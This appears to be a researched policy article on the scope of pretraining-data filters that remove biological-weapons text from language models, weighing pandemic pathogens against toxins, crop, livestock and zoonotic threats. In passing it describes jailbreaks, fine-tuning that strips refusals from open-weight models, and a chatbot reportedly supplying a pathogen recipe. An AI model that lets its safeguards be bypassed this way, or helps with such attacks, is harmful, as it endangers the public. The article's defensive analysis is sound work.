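# Which Biological Threats Training-Data Filters Should Cover: Toxins, Crop and Livestock Pathogens, and Zoonotic Research

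## What a biothreat filter does and which agents are in dispute

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, and it includes virology papers and histories of germ warfare along with unrelated material such as recipes. A pretraining filter removes chosen documents before pretraining so that the model never learns from them.

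Some AI developers use such filters to remove text about biological weapons. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data of a model released that year for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on what remained. Companies rarely publish what they remove, so the public debate relies on a handful of research papers.

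A filter's scope is the set of agents and topics it targets. An agent is anything biological that does the harm, whether a virus, a bacterium, a fungus or a poison. The published filters were developed around viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Researchers and policy writers disagree on whether filters should also cover toxins, crop and livestock diseases, and research on animal viruses that may infect people.

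### Why developers remove text at all

Most safeguards act on a finished model. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests or use other programs to screen its inputs and outputs. The knowledge stays in the model, and users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusals.

The problem is worse for open-weight models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download the model, run it without oversight and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen text, is enough to remove refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a research group that trains open-weight models, explains the intuition behind filtering, which is that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a subject it has no knowledge of.

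The research so far supports that intuition. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that fine-tuning can rapidly undo "unlearning", the attempt to erase a subject after pretraining, whereas filtering the text beforehand holds up better. In the paper that accompanies EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that filtered models withstood a far greater amount of hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added later. None of these teams tested actual weapons knowledge. Two used medicine as a stand-in, and O'Brien and colleagues used publishable biology close to the hazardous kind. Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using text that a user pastes into the prompt or that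 the model finds with a search tool.

### The blocklist and the classifier

Filters rely on two common tools. A blocklist is a list of terms whose presence in a document triggers its removal or further review. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely each document is to belong to the unwanted category, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of 6,178 terms followed by a classifier. The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* gives a simplified example. The sentence "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains the blocked word "pathogens", so the blocklist passes it to the classifier, which gives it a low score, and the sentence stays in the training data. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no blocked word and never reaches the classifier. (The real pipeline required two blocked terms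 in a document.) Looking up words takes little enough compute to do across hundreds of millions of documents, but a blocklist alone would remove a good deal of public health advice that the classifier is meant to keep. The team set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a document could be removed even if the classifier scored it as unlikely to be unwanted.

### Who might do harm, and with what

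A developer using either tool still has to decide what counts as unwanted. That depends on a threat model, which states who might do harm, with what, and which steps a safeguard is meant to block. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) groups possible actors by what AI would add to their abilities, which the field calls uplift. Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but remain short of practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the information. Insiders can bypass many controls, which makes safeguards inside a model less effective against them. States gain the least relative to what they can already do, although a small gain may matter more in their hands.

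A developer worried about a lone novice with a pandemic virus will filter different topics from one worried about a group that wants to ruin a country's cattle trade. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, criticize AI companies and their advisers for focusing on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglecting other threats. Whether or not they are right about the balance of risk, many disputes over scope do begin with different assumptions about the attacker, and these can lead two people who agree on every fact about an agent to disagree on whether to filter it.

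### The groups of agents

Six groups of agents come up repeatedly in the debate. The examples below all come from the United States list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government regulates as severe threats to people, animals or plants.

| Group | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential pandemic pathogens | Likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious disease | Variola virus (smallpox) |
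| Other human pathogens | Cause serious disease in people but pass between them little or not at all | *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax) |
| Toxins | Poisons that living organisms produce; they harm those exposed but do not reproduce or spread from person to person | Botulinum neurotoxins |
| Livestock pathogens | Cause disease in farm animals, including poultry | Foot-and-mouth disease virus |
| Crop pathogens | Cause disease in cultivated plants | *Xanthomonas oryzae* (a disease of rice) |
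| Zoonotic agents | Pass from animals to people, a passage known as spillover | Rift Valley fever virus |

These groups overlap because they are defined by different properties. Two are defined by how well an agent spreads among people, two by which host it sickens, one by whether it can reproduce, and one by how it reaches people. Avian influenza virus kills poultry and sometimes infects people, so it is both a livestock pathogen and a zoonotic agent, and a strain that spread easily between people would also be a potential pandemic pathogen. Anthrax is a disease of grazing animals that people can catch but almost never pass to one another, so it appears in three rows of the table. Foot-and-mouth disease virus is easier to classify because it devastates cattle and pigs but almost never infects people, and a filter limited to human disease would have no reason to cover it.

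Botulinum neurotoxins raise a different difficulty. The toxin does not spread, but a living bacterium makes it, and doctors use it as a medicine. Because text about the toxin often also discusses the bacterium or a treatment, a filter aimed at the toxin can remove that material too.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 prompts for testing which biological questions a model refuses, instead sorts agents by type: viruses, bacteria, toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease), fungi and parasites. Agricultural diseases have no separate category and appear under several of these. The team also sorts topics into tiers. It proposes keeping the narrowest tier, which contains the highest-risk topics, out of training data, and holds that models should never refuse questions in a broad tier of ordinary biology. A developer can thus define a filter's scope by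 both agent and kind of information, and can remove only a small part of what is known about an agent.

Developers of models that learn from genetic sequences rather than prose have mostly limited their filtering to viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two such models. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi, and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2's rule is wider than a pandemic filter because it covers viruses of crops and livestock as well as those of people, but narrower than a general biothreat filter because it does not cover bacteria or fungi. A filter's scope therefore can't be described on a single scale from narrow to broad.

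### Zoonotic agents and spillover research

Unlike a zoonotic agent, which is an organism, spillover research is a kind of study. Scientists ask which animal viruses could infect people, where those viruses circulate and what keeps them from crossing over. Health agencies use the results to decide what to watch for. Some of this work concerns viruses that have never made anyone ill and are not on any list.

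The difference affects the choice of tool. Keyword filters are good at removing specific facts, while trained classifiers can pick out more abstract ideas, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods. A blocklist can include a virus's name, but it will do badly at identifying a type of research such as spillover studies, which share much of their vocabulary with other virology papers.

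Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) had to draw the same boundary in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which proposes five levels of control, numbered 0 to 4, for biological data such as sequences and laboratory measurements. Level 2 includes data on host range and on crossover from animals, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Level 3 includes data on how readily viruses spread among people or how ill they make them, as well as some data on pathogens from animals already known as likely sources of spillover. Data on the same animal virus can therefore fall into either level, depending on the property under study. The scheme deals with viruses and with data for specialised models, so it does not apply directly to a text filter, where a single article may discuss all of these properties.

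### Why scope comes before training

A developer can change a refusal policy after a model is trained, but one who later decides that a pretraining filter should have covered crop diseases has to pretrain the model again. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it yields one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wants one version that can discuss advanced virology and another that cannot must train two models, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. Even the small models trained by O'Brien and colleagues each took about five days on 128 high-end processors.

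Anthropic's post describes a method that loosens the constraint. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate compartments for separate subjects, so that text on virology, for example, changes only the virology compartment, which the developer can delete afterwards. With four subjects, one training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its released models. Developers could wait until after training to choose which compartments to switch off, but they would still have to sort the text into subjects beforehand. Any subject they had not marked out would end up in the general part of the model and stay there.

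The sorting needs labelled examples, and these determine what the filter covers more than any written policy does. O'Brien and colleagues started from two collections of papers that came with WMDP-Bio, a public test of proxy knowledge: 24,453 papers to remove and 66,360 on general biology to keep. A language model drew the blocklist terms from the first collection, and the classifier learned mainly from the contrast between the two. A subject missing from the first collection therefore supplies no terms and no examples of what to remove, and if papers on it are in the second, the classifier learns to let them through. The filter may still catch papers on that subject by chance, since papers on different pathogens share much of their vocabulary.

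The team saw a related weakness in its own labels. Nearly all the examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained on those might do poorly on a lecture transcript or a news story. So the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. This widened the range of styles but not the range of agents. They also acknowledge that they did not try to settle where the boundary should be and adopted the existing test as their target, so the best-documented public filter takes its scope from that test.

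Widening the filter requires experts as well as a decision. O'Brien and colleagues cite figures showing that the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover subjects outside biology, cost more than $200,000 to make. Rathi and Radford found that a mediocre classifier can still work well if the developer lowers its threshold and trains at sufficient scale. This helps somewhat when labels are noisy. It helps less when there are no labels, because lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter about material it has learned to detect but doesn't train it to detect anything else.

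### Four views on scope

The narrowest view is that filters should remove only text about pathogens that could cause a human pandemic, because no other biological agent threatens harm on that scale. A broader view is that they should cover any agent that could cause grave harm to people, animals or crops. A third is that developers should use the control lists that governments already maintain for other purposes. A fourth is that text on most of these agents should stay in the training data, and that developers should rely on refusals, monitoring and restricted access once the model is trained.

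## The case for filtering only pandemic-capable pathogens

A poison harms only the people it reaches, but a virus that passes easily from person to person can kill people who were nowhere near its release. Its death toll depends more on how it spreads than on how many people the attacker exposed. On this view, most of the expected harm from biological weapons comes from a small group of agents, so a filter aimed at that group can remove most of the danger and leave nearly all of biology in the training data.

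The published arguments for this mostly concern what to test AI models for, and only indirectly what to filter. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that governments and developers should test first for abilities that could help someone create transmissible, pandemic-capable agents. They accept that toxins and non-transmissible pathogens can endanger large groups of people, but call them "self-limited". A pandemic also strains hospitals and pushes governments into severe containment measures that cause further harm. They point out that United States policy on risky research already gives the highest priority for oversight to work on potential pandemic pathogens.

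### How spread changes the arithmetic

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much spread can matter. Two attackers each expose 100 people, one to a poison and the other to a virus. Everyone who catches the virus infects two more people, and each round of new infections is a generation. After *n* generations the virus has infected 100 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) people.

| Generation | New infections | Total infected by the virus | Total harmed by the poison |
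|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 700 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 6,300 | 100 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 204,700 | 100 |

If 1 percent of those affected die in each case, the virus has killed about 2,047 people after ten generations and the poison has killed one. Expected harm is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability of the attack, so the poison attack would have to be about 2,000 times as likely as the viral one to deserve equal attention. A poison that kills half the people it reaches would still have to be about 40 times as likely.

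The result depends on the other assumptions, though. If each infected person infects only 0.8 others on average, the outbreak dies out before it reaches 500 cases. The argument therefore covers only agents that can sustain their own spread, a much smaller set than all infectious agents. If health authorities bring the average down from 2 to 0.5 after the fourth generation, the outbreak ends at about 4,700 cases instead of passing 200,000. A poison that reached 100,000 people at once would do about half as much harm as the virus in the table, assuming equal death rates.

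The arithmetic of multiplying infections also does not account for how likely each attack is. It does not address the objection, made by critics of the narrow view, that pandemics are a poor stand-in for other kinds of attack.

### The threat model behind WMDP-Bio

A filter can prevent only the harm that a model would have added, so total harm isn't quite the right measure for deciding what to filter. The case for filtering only pandemic-capable pathogens requires showing that AI adds more to the danger from transmissible agents than to the danger from other biological threats.

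Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make a claim of this sort to justify the scope of WMDP-Bio, the biology section of *The WMDP Benchmark*. In their threat model, AI could help an attacker either by giving more people access to existing threats or by opening up new areas of biology. They write that they "primarily focus" on transmissible potential pandemic agents, such as influenza and smallpox, and that they include some material on highly lethal agents that do not spread, such as anthrax. They chose this focus because they believe most of the emerging risk comes from advances in synthetic biology and bioengineering that make transmissible agents easier to obtain or modify, but they offer no estimate to support this. Even if they are right about where risk is growing, other agents could account for much of the risk today.

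The team divided weapon development into stages, from the first idea to testing the result, and chose six categories of question to cover them. An early version of the test had 1,520 biology questions.

| WMDP-Bio category | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use virology | Virus research with both beneficial and harmful uses | 240 |
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism | Past weapons programmes and attacks | 502 together with the next row |
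| Reverse genetics and easy editing | Techniques for reconstructing and altering viruses | See above |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Published research on making pathogens more transmissible or more harmful | 281 |
| Viral vector research | Viruses used to carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy | 345 |
| Expanding access | Knowledge that could widen access to dangerous agents | 152 |

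The categories on dual-use virology, enhanced pathogens and viral vectors together make up 57 percent of the questions. Agents that do not spread presumably appear mostly in questions about the history of weapons programmes and attacks.

The WMDP-Bio questions are meant to exclude the most dangerous knowledge. The question writers looked for its precursors, neighbours and components, on the theory that a model without this knowledge would also lack the rest. The only check on this theory used 122 biology questions that experts had flagged as too sensitive to publish, which the team kept as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team tried to remove knowledge of the subject from them. That is decent evidence that the public questions track more hazardous knowledge of the same kind. But the private questions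 came from the same process and threat model, so the check doesn't show whether a model with a low WMDP-Bio score also lacks knowledge of toxins or crop diseases.

### How much science a narrow filter spares

Every subject added to a filter removes some legitimate knowledge from a model. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) called it infeasible to test models for every possible biological accident or misdeed. It said the safety gained would not justify the loss of scientific knowledge and public-health preparedness, and recommended "a scalpel rather than an ax". The later, published version of the paper uses milder language, calling the task a significant challenge. It drops the sentence about those losses but keeps the scalpel recommendation.

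Li and colleagues used their own unlearning method to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two trained models, then tested what other knowledge the models had lost. Every test question had four choices, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
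| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| WMDP chemistry | 44.2% | 40.5% | 54.4% | 50.2% |

College biology scores held up well in the smaller model and fell about six points in the larger one. Virology scores collapsed in both, even though the virology test is a standard academic one with no questions selected for danger. The team acknowledges that its method removed too much. It used general Wikipedia text to represent the knowledge worth keeping, and suggests that biology papers would have made the removal more precise. A pretraining filter works differently and may do better or worse. Still, the results suggest the claim that filtering spares science holds for biology as a whole but is much weaker for virology, the subject that people working on pandemic preparedness need most.

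The category on viral vectors raises the same doubt. Researchers use these vectors in gene therapy, and Li and colleagues grant that the work has significant medical benefits. They included it because they think wide access to it benefits the general public little and could do real harm. That may be right, but including it makes a pandemic filter broader than its name suggests, since nearly a quarter of the early WMDP-Bio questions concern a medical technology.

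The team did not try to erase chemistry knowledge, and chemistry scores fell by only about four points. Removing knowledge of one field leaves a neighboring field mostly intact. This helps developers who want to protect useful science, but it also means they can't rely on a virology filter to remove other weapons knowledge.

### From a test to a filter

Li and colleagues built two collections of papers for unlearning, one to forget and one to keep. The first consists of the papers from which they wrote the WMDP-Bio questions. For the second, they sampled papers across general biology, left out those already in the first, and used keywords for the six categories to exclude others. They released this second collection for others to use, but used Wikipedia text instead in their main experiments.

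O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist and classifier from these collections, then used the WMDP-Bio questions to judge how much hazardous knowledge the filtered models had not learned. The test's emphasis on transmissible agents therefore shaped both the filter's training labels and the measure of whether the filter worked.

This arrangement makes the narrow scope hard to notice from the results. Ignoring livestock disease does not worsen a filter's result on WMDP-Bio. Covering it would improve the result little or not at all, and might reduce the model's performance on tests of general biology. A developer who relies on the available test could therefore leave livestock disease out without believing it is unimportant.

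Company filters may draw on wider sources than WMDP. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff helped write WMDP, reports in its *2025 in Review* that it gave AI developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for pretraining filters. Those lists are not public. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio says it is worried about uplift involving "pathogens or toxins" that could credibly cause mass harm, which is broader than the WMDP threat model. The lists could be equally broad, but a general description of risk is weak evidence of what they contain.

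### How companies define biological risk

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which model abilities would call for stronger protections. Anthropic and OpenAI define biological risk in their frameworks by the scale of harm and the attacker's skill, and mostly don't specify the type of biological agent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Toxins, animals and plants do not appear in either definition. Anthropic (2026) had revised the higher threshold in May, "to better track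 the threat model of concern". That threshold is meant for events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A pandemic is clearly the benchmark, although any other weapon that did as much damage would also count.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its lower biological and chemical threshold covers helping novices create known threats, whether or not these spread. The higher threshold includes helping an expert create something comparable to a new "Class A" agent, a term OpenAI takes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and explains as high mortality and ease of transmission. That explanation is narrower than the agency's own Category A, which includes anthrax and botulism, diseases that do not normally pass between people. OpenAI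 also builds safeguards against chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower bar. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it keeps the earlier framework as its foundation. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. A toxin attack or a livestock epidemic could pass that bar without coming close to a pandemic. However, the document's biological tiers hardly differ from the earlier thresholds and contain no reference to toxins, animals or plants.

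Other industry documents also start from severity. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from high-impact capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, limited its main paper on biological safeguards, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), to severe, large-scale catastrophes. The paper lists toxins among the things a company might monitor users' requests for. Its examples of text to filter are protocols for engineering pathogens, procedures for making weapons, and other biological knowledge that could enable harm, a category vague enough to include or exclude toxins. The Forum's later brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), covers the use of specialised biology software by AI systems that act on their own. According to the brief, this combination could make misuse more accessible, more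 sophisticated, faster and larger in scale.

These definitions only partly support the narrow view. A developer has good reason to concentrate on agents that spread if its yardstick is COVID-19, but not if its yardstick is 50 deaths or $1 billion. The definitions also don't specify which papers to remove, so a company could adopt any of them and still choose a broad filter.

### Pandemics among animals and plants

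The argument from spread also applies to pathogens with non-human hosts. If each infected farm infects two more, the number of infected farms grows exactly as the number of patients did in the toy calculation. Pannu and colleagues accept this, and their first priority includes both human pandemics and "similar pandemic-like events in animals, plants or the environment".

The narrow view has two versions. One covers only pathogens that could cause a human pandemic, which leaves out foot-and-mouth disease. The other covers any agent that can sustain its own spread, which includes foot-and-mouth disease and crop diseases that behave the same way, but not botulinum toxin or anthrax. The second version follows more directly from the arithmetic. To prefer the first, a developer must also argue that losing herds or harvests matters much less than losing human lives, or that AI adds little to the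 danger of such losses. Those claims are arguable, but they don't follow from how a disease spreads.

Pannu and colleagues also object to basing tests on lists of named pathogens, which they consider too rigid for a fast-moving technology. They prefer to test for abilities that United States policy already treats as worrying, such as changing which hosts an agent can infect or making it resistant to treatment. Several of these apply to toxins as well as pathogens, and they think all of them should be assessed eventually. Applying the same approach to training data would mean filtering by kind of research instead of by name. A developer could try to do this with a classifier, since a blocklist mostly can't recognize kinds of research.

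### Omissions with and without a reason

The two teams most relevant to the narrow view treat the disputed groups quite differently.

| Group | Li and colleagues, in choosing test material | Pannu and colleagues, in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|
| Potential pandemic pathogens | Main focus | First priority |
| Human pathogens that do not spread between people | Some material, because they expect less of the emerging risk here | Lower priority, because the harm limits itself |
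| Toxins | Absent from the biology threat model | Lower priority, for the same reason |
| Livestock and crop pathogens | Absent from the biology threat model | First priority if they could cause a pandemic-like event |
| Zoonotic agents | Not a separate group | A change in which hosts an agent infects is an ability of concern |

There is an argument, sound or not, for a filter that gives little weight to anthrax, but there is none for leaving livestock and crop diseases out of a filter built on WMDP-Bio. Li and colleagues do not explain the omission, and the researchers who adopted their papers did not try to settle which threats a filter should cover. Under the most detailed published case for putting pandemics first, a filter would cover the worst of those diseases. Toxins fall in between, because there is a published reason for ranking them lower but no sign that it influenced the dataset.

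Other gaps exist because Li and colleagues kept certain material out of their public test, since publishing it might help an attacker. That was sensible for a public test, but a developer who uses the test to define what is dangerous will leave out the same material.

Even when researchers give reasons for leaving a threat out, those reasons do not transfer easily to a filter. Pannu and colleagues propose an order of work for evaluators, who can test for pandemic abilities this year and for toxins next year. A developer who filters only pandemic text has to pretrain the model again to filter anything else. Using their proposal to justify a pandemic-only filter therefore requires a further premise, that removing more text would do more harm than it would prevent. Li and colleagues made this kind of judgement about chemistry. They tested what models know about chemistry but did not try to erase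 that knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. They made no such judgement about crop or livestock disease.

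## The case for filtering every severe biological threat, whatever its target

People who favour a broader filter judge threats by how much harm an attack could do, however it spreads. They would remove text about a weapon that could kill hundreds of people or wreck a country's farming from the training data, even if the weapon could never start a pandemic. As with the narrow view, most of the published argument is about which tests to run on AI models, and applying it to filters takes a good deal more work.

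### The argument in *Time*

Hersman and Nelson made the best-known version of the case in *Time* in February 2026. They begin in 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box of test tubes into a government building next to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson are glad that officials and companies took notice, but they object that the field then focused on this one scenario, a lone person with a virus, and gave much less attention to states, terrorist groups and other weapons.

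Hersman and Nelson argue mainly that pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for other threats, because the steps for making a chemical weapon, an explosive or a biological agent that does not spread differ from the steps for making one that spreads. They also think the neglected threats are more probable and could still kill many people and devastate communities. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but do not report whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. Hersman and Nelson warn that someone who tries out AI for a chemical attack today may be practicing for a biological one, and that safeguards designed only for the worst case will miss this.

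They want separate tests for different threats, and a broader set of risk categories drawn up with experts' help. They also want governments and companies to work together through staff with security clearances. Companies lack the classified intelligence to judge which threats are real, and governments don't know as much as the companies do about their models and suspicious users.

The charge of neglect is fair to some developers and less fair to others. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has one risk tier for medium-impact biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and another for high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts. But nine months after the *Time* article, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial of whether a new model helped novices plan an attack, and its high-harm case was again a virus. (The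 trial had 20 participants, and its results were not statistically significant.)

Hersman and Nelson do not discuss crops or livestock and do not propose removing anything from training data. Anyone who cites them to support a filter that covers every severe biological threat extends their argument on both points.

### From separate tests to separate filters

The technical premise has some experimental support. The two models from which Li and colleagues erased virology kept nearly all their chemistry.

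The fact that a virology filter leaves a model's knowledge of another field intact isn't enough reason to filter that field, since it leaves knowledge of tax law intact too. To justify filtering another field, a developer needs reason to believe that the model would contribute to an attack, that the attack would be severe, and that removing the text would prevent more harm than it caused. It also matters whether a less burdensome safeguard would be enough. Hersman and Nelson argue that an attack would be severe but say little about the other conditions.

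In one respect, the premise that viruses are a poor proxy for toxins weakens the case for extending the filters. If it is true, evidence that AI helps people work with viruses is poor evidence that it helps them with toxins. Each group of agents needs its own evidence of uplift, and most of the testing so far has been on viruses.

Some of the other reasons given for filtering fit different safeguards better. Monitoring users' requests can reveal warning signs, but filtering training data can't. States gain the least from a model, so a filter would probably hinder them little. The case for filtering is stronger for organised groups and lone attackers using open-weight models, because no company can monitor their requests.

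### Tests for bacteria and toxins

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (2025), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues set out to build a test for another group of agents, starting with bacteria. They think the WMDP benchmark focuses too much on sophisticated threats and too little on simpler ones. They believe attackers with little skill matter because they are more likely than experts to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model and can still do substantial harm.

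Their framework breaks an attack down into levels, so that every question in the test belongs to a particular activity.

| Level | Contents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity in an attack | 9 |
| Element | A part of a category | 27 |
| Task | A specific activity within an element | 117 |
| Query | A question an attacker might ask to complete a task | 1,361 |

Ten biosecurity experts helped define the first three levels. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote 2,991 queries. The non-experts stood in for attackers who don't know the science. The team cut the number of queries by more than half, dropping duplicates, questions that people could easily answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general. It shares the full list of tasks only with vetted users, because the list could serve as a blueprint.

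The levels are meant to fix a problem with single scores. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 questions, in ten groups of ten. One answers four questions correctly in every group and scores 40. The other answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. Whether the second model is more dangerous depends on which five groups it got right, and the total doesn't show that. Judging a filter's scope by one overall biology score has the same problem, because the score could hide that a model answers no questions about viruses correctly but many about bacteria.

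The framework may be hard to turn into a filter for two reasons. First, about 27 percent of its queries concern deciding whether to pursue a biological weapon, choosing a target or keeping the plan secret, and a filter trained on biology papers would probably remove little of the text relevant to these. Second, as Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge, questions from an unskilled attacker may look just like questions from an innocent beginner. The same must be true of documents, since novice attackers and nursing students both need introductory microbiology. Extending a filter to simple threats could therefore remove more ordinary science than extending it to another exotic pathogen.

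In two companion papers, Ackerman (2025) describes how the team generated the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of prompts, and Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, describe using it. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a later framework for AI systems that carry out biological research, calls the work an important step but criticizes it for lacking an explicit scale of how risk escalates. For its own comparison, though, *BioVeil MATRIX* uses an older test, WMDP, as the most standard reference point.

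Toxins have received less coverage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes 510 questions on whether given proteins are toxic, alongside questions on viruses and past weapons programmes. Drug developers also predict toxicity routinely, so a high score is weak evidence of weapons capability.

Better reporting would at least show which threats a developer had tested for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for model reports, would have developers state which threat model each test addresses. Its sample text illustrates the proxy problem. The threat is a small group of novices trying to make a Tier 1 select agent, a class that includes bacteria and a toxin as well as viruses, but the test consists of virology questions. Readers could see this mismatch because the report would state both the threat and the test.

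### What the law counts as a catastrophe

"Severe" needs a threshold, and lawmakers have recently supplied some. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

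New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced the state's earlier definition of harm with "catastrophic risk". The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same threshold of "more than fifty people" dead or seriously injured, or "more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss, from a single incident.

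Because of the word "or", property damage alone can meet the threshold in both states. Animals and crops are property, and neither act limits biological weapons to those aimed at people, so an attack that destroyed more than $1 billion worth of cattle should count.

Lost trade is harder. A livestock disease can close export markets while killing few animals, and it is unclear whether a farmer's lost sales are "damage to, or loss of, property". Both acts define property as tangible or intangible, which helps, and both exclude falls in the value of shares. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis describes, covered damage to "rights in money or property". The final version dropped the reference to money. That might be a tidier way of saying the same thing, or it might narrow the law, and a court could read it either way. (The draft also set the human threshold at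 more than 100 people.)

A toxin attack with few deaths could qualify too, because serious injuries count towards the 50. The Rajneeshee group used bacteria in Oregon to carry out the largest bioterrorist attack in United States history. It made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. If "serious injury" means an injury that needs hospital treatment, the attack falls just short of 50.

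Two other phrases narrow both laws. "Expert-level assistance" seems to exclude much of the elementary help that Ackerman and colleagues worry about. Neither law counts a risk from information a model outputs if that information is already public in a substantially similar form from another source. Pretraining filters mostly remove public text, and a model that only repeated a published paper would not create a catastrophic risk under either law, although one that combined many papers into expert guidance might.

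The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has no casualty or dollar threshold. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must always assess four specified risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One is "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents", which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing their potential impact. The Code's wider examples of risk include economic security, the environment and "non-human welfare". The Code therefore covers a biological attack on farming, as well as a toxin attack that kills a handful of people. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Code's requirements.

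| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human threshold | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | The same | None |
| Property threshold | More than $1 billion | The same | None |
| Can property damage alone qualify? | Yes | Yes | Probably; the Code sets no minimum harm |
| Attack on agriculture | Yes, if direct losses are large enough; lost trade is uncertain | The same | Yes, as a biological attack |
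| Toxin attack with few deaths | Yes, if more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or property losses pass $1 billion | The same | Yes |
| Duty to filter pretraining data | No | No | No |

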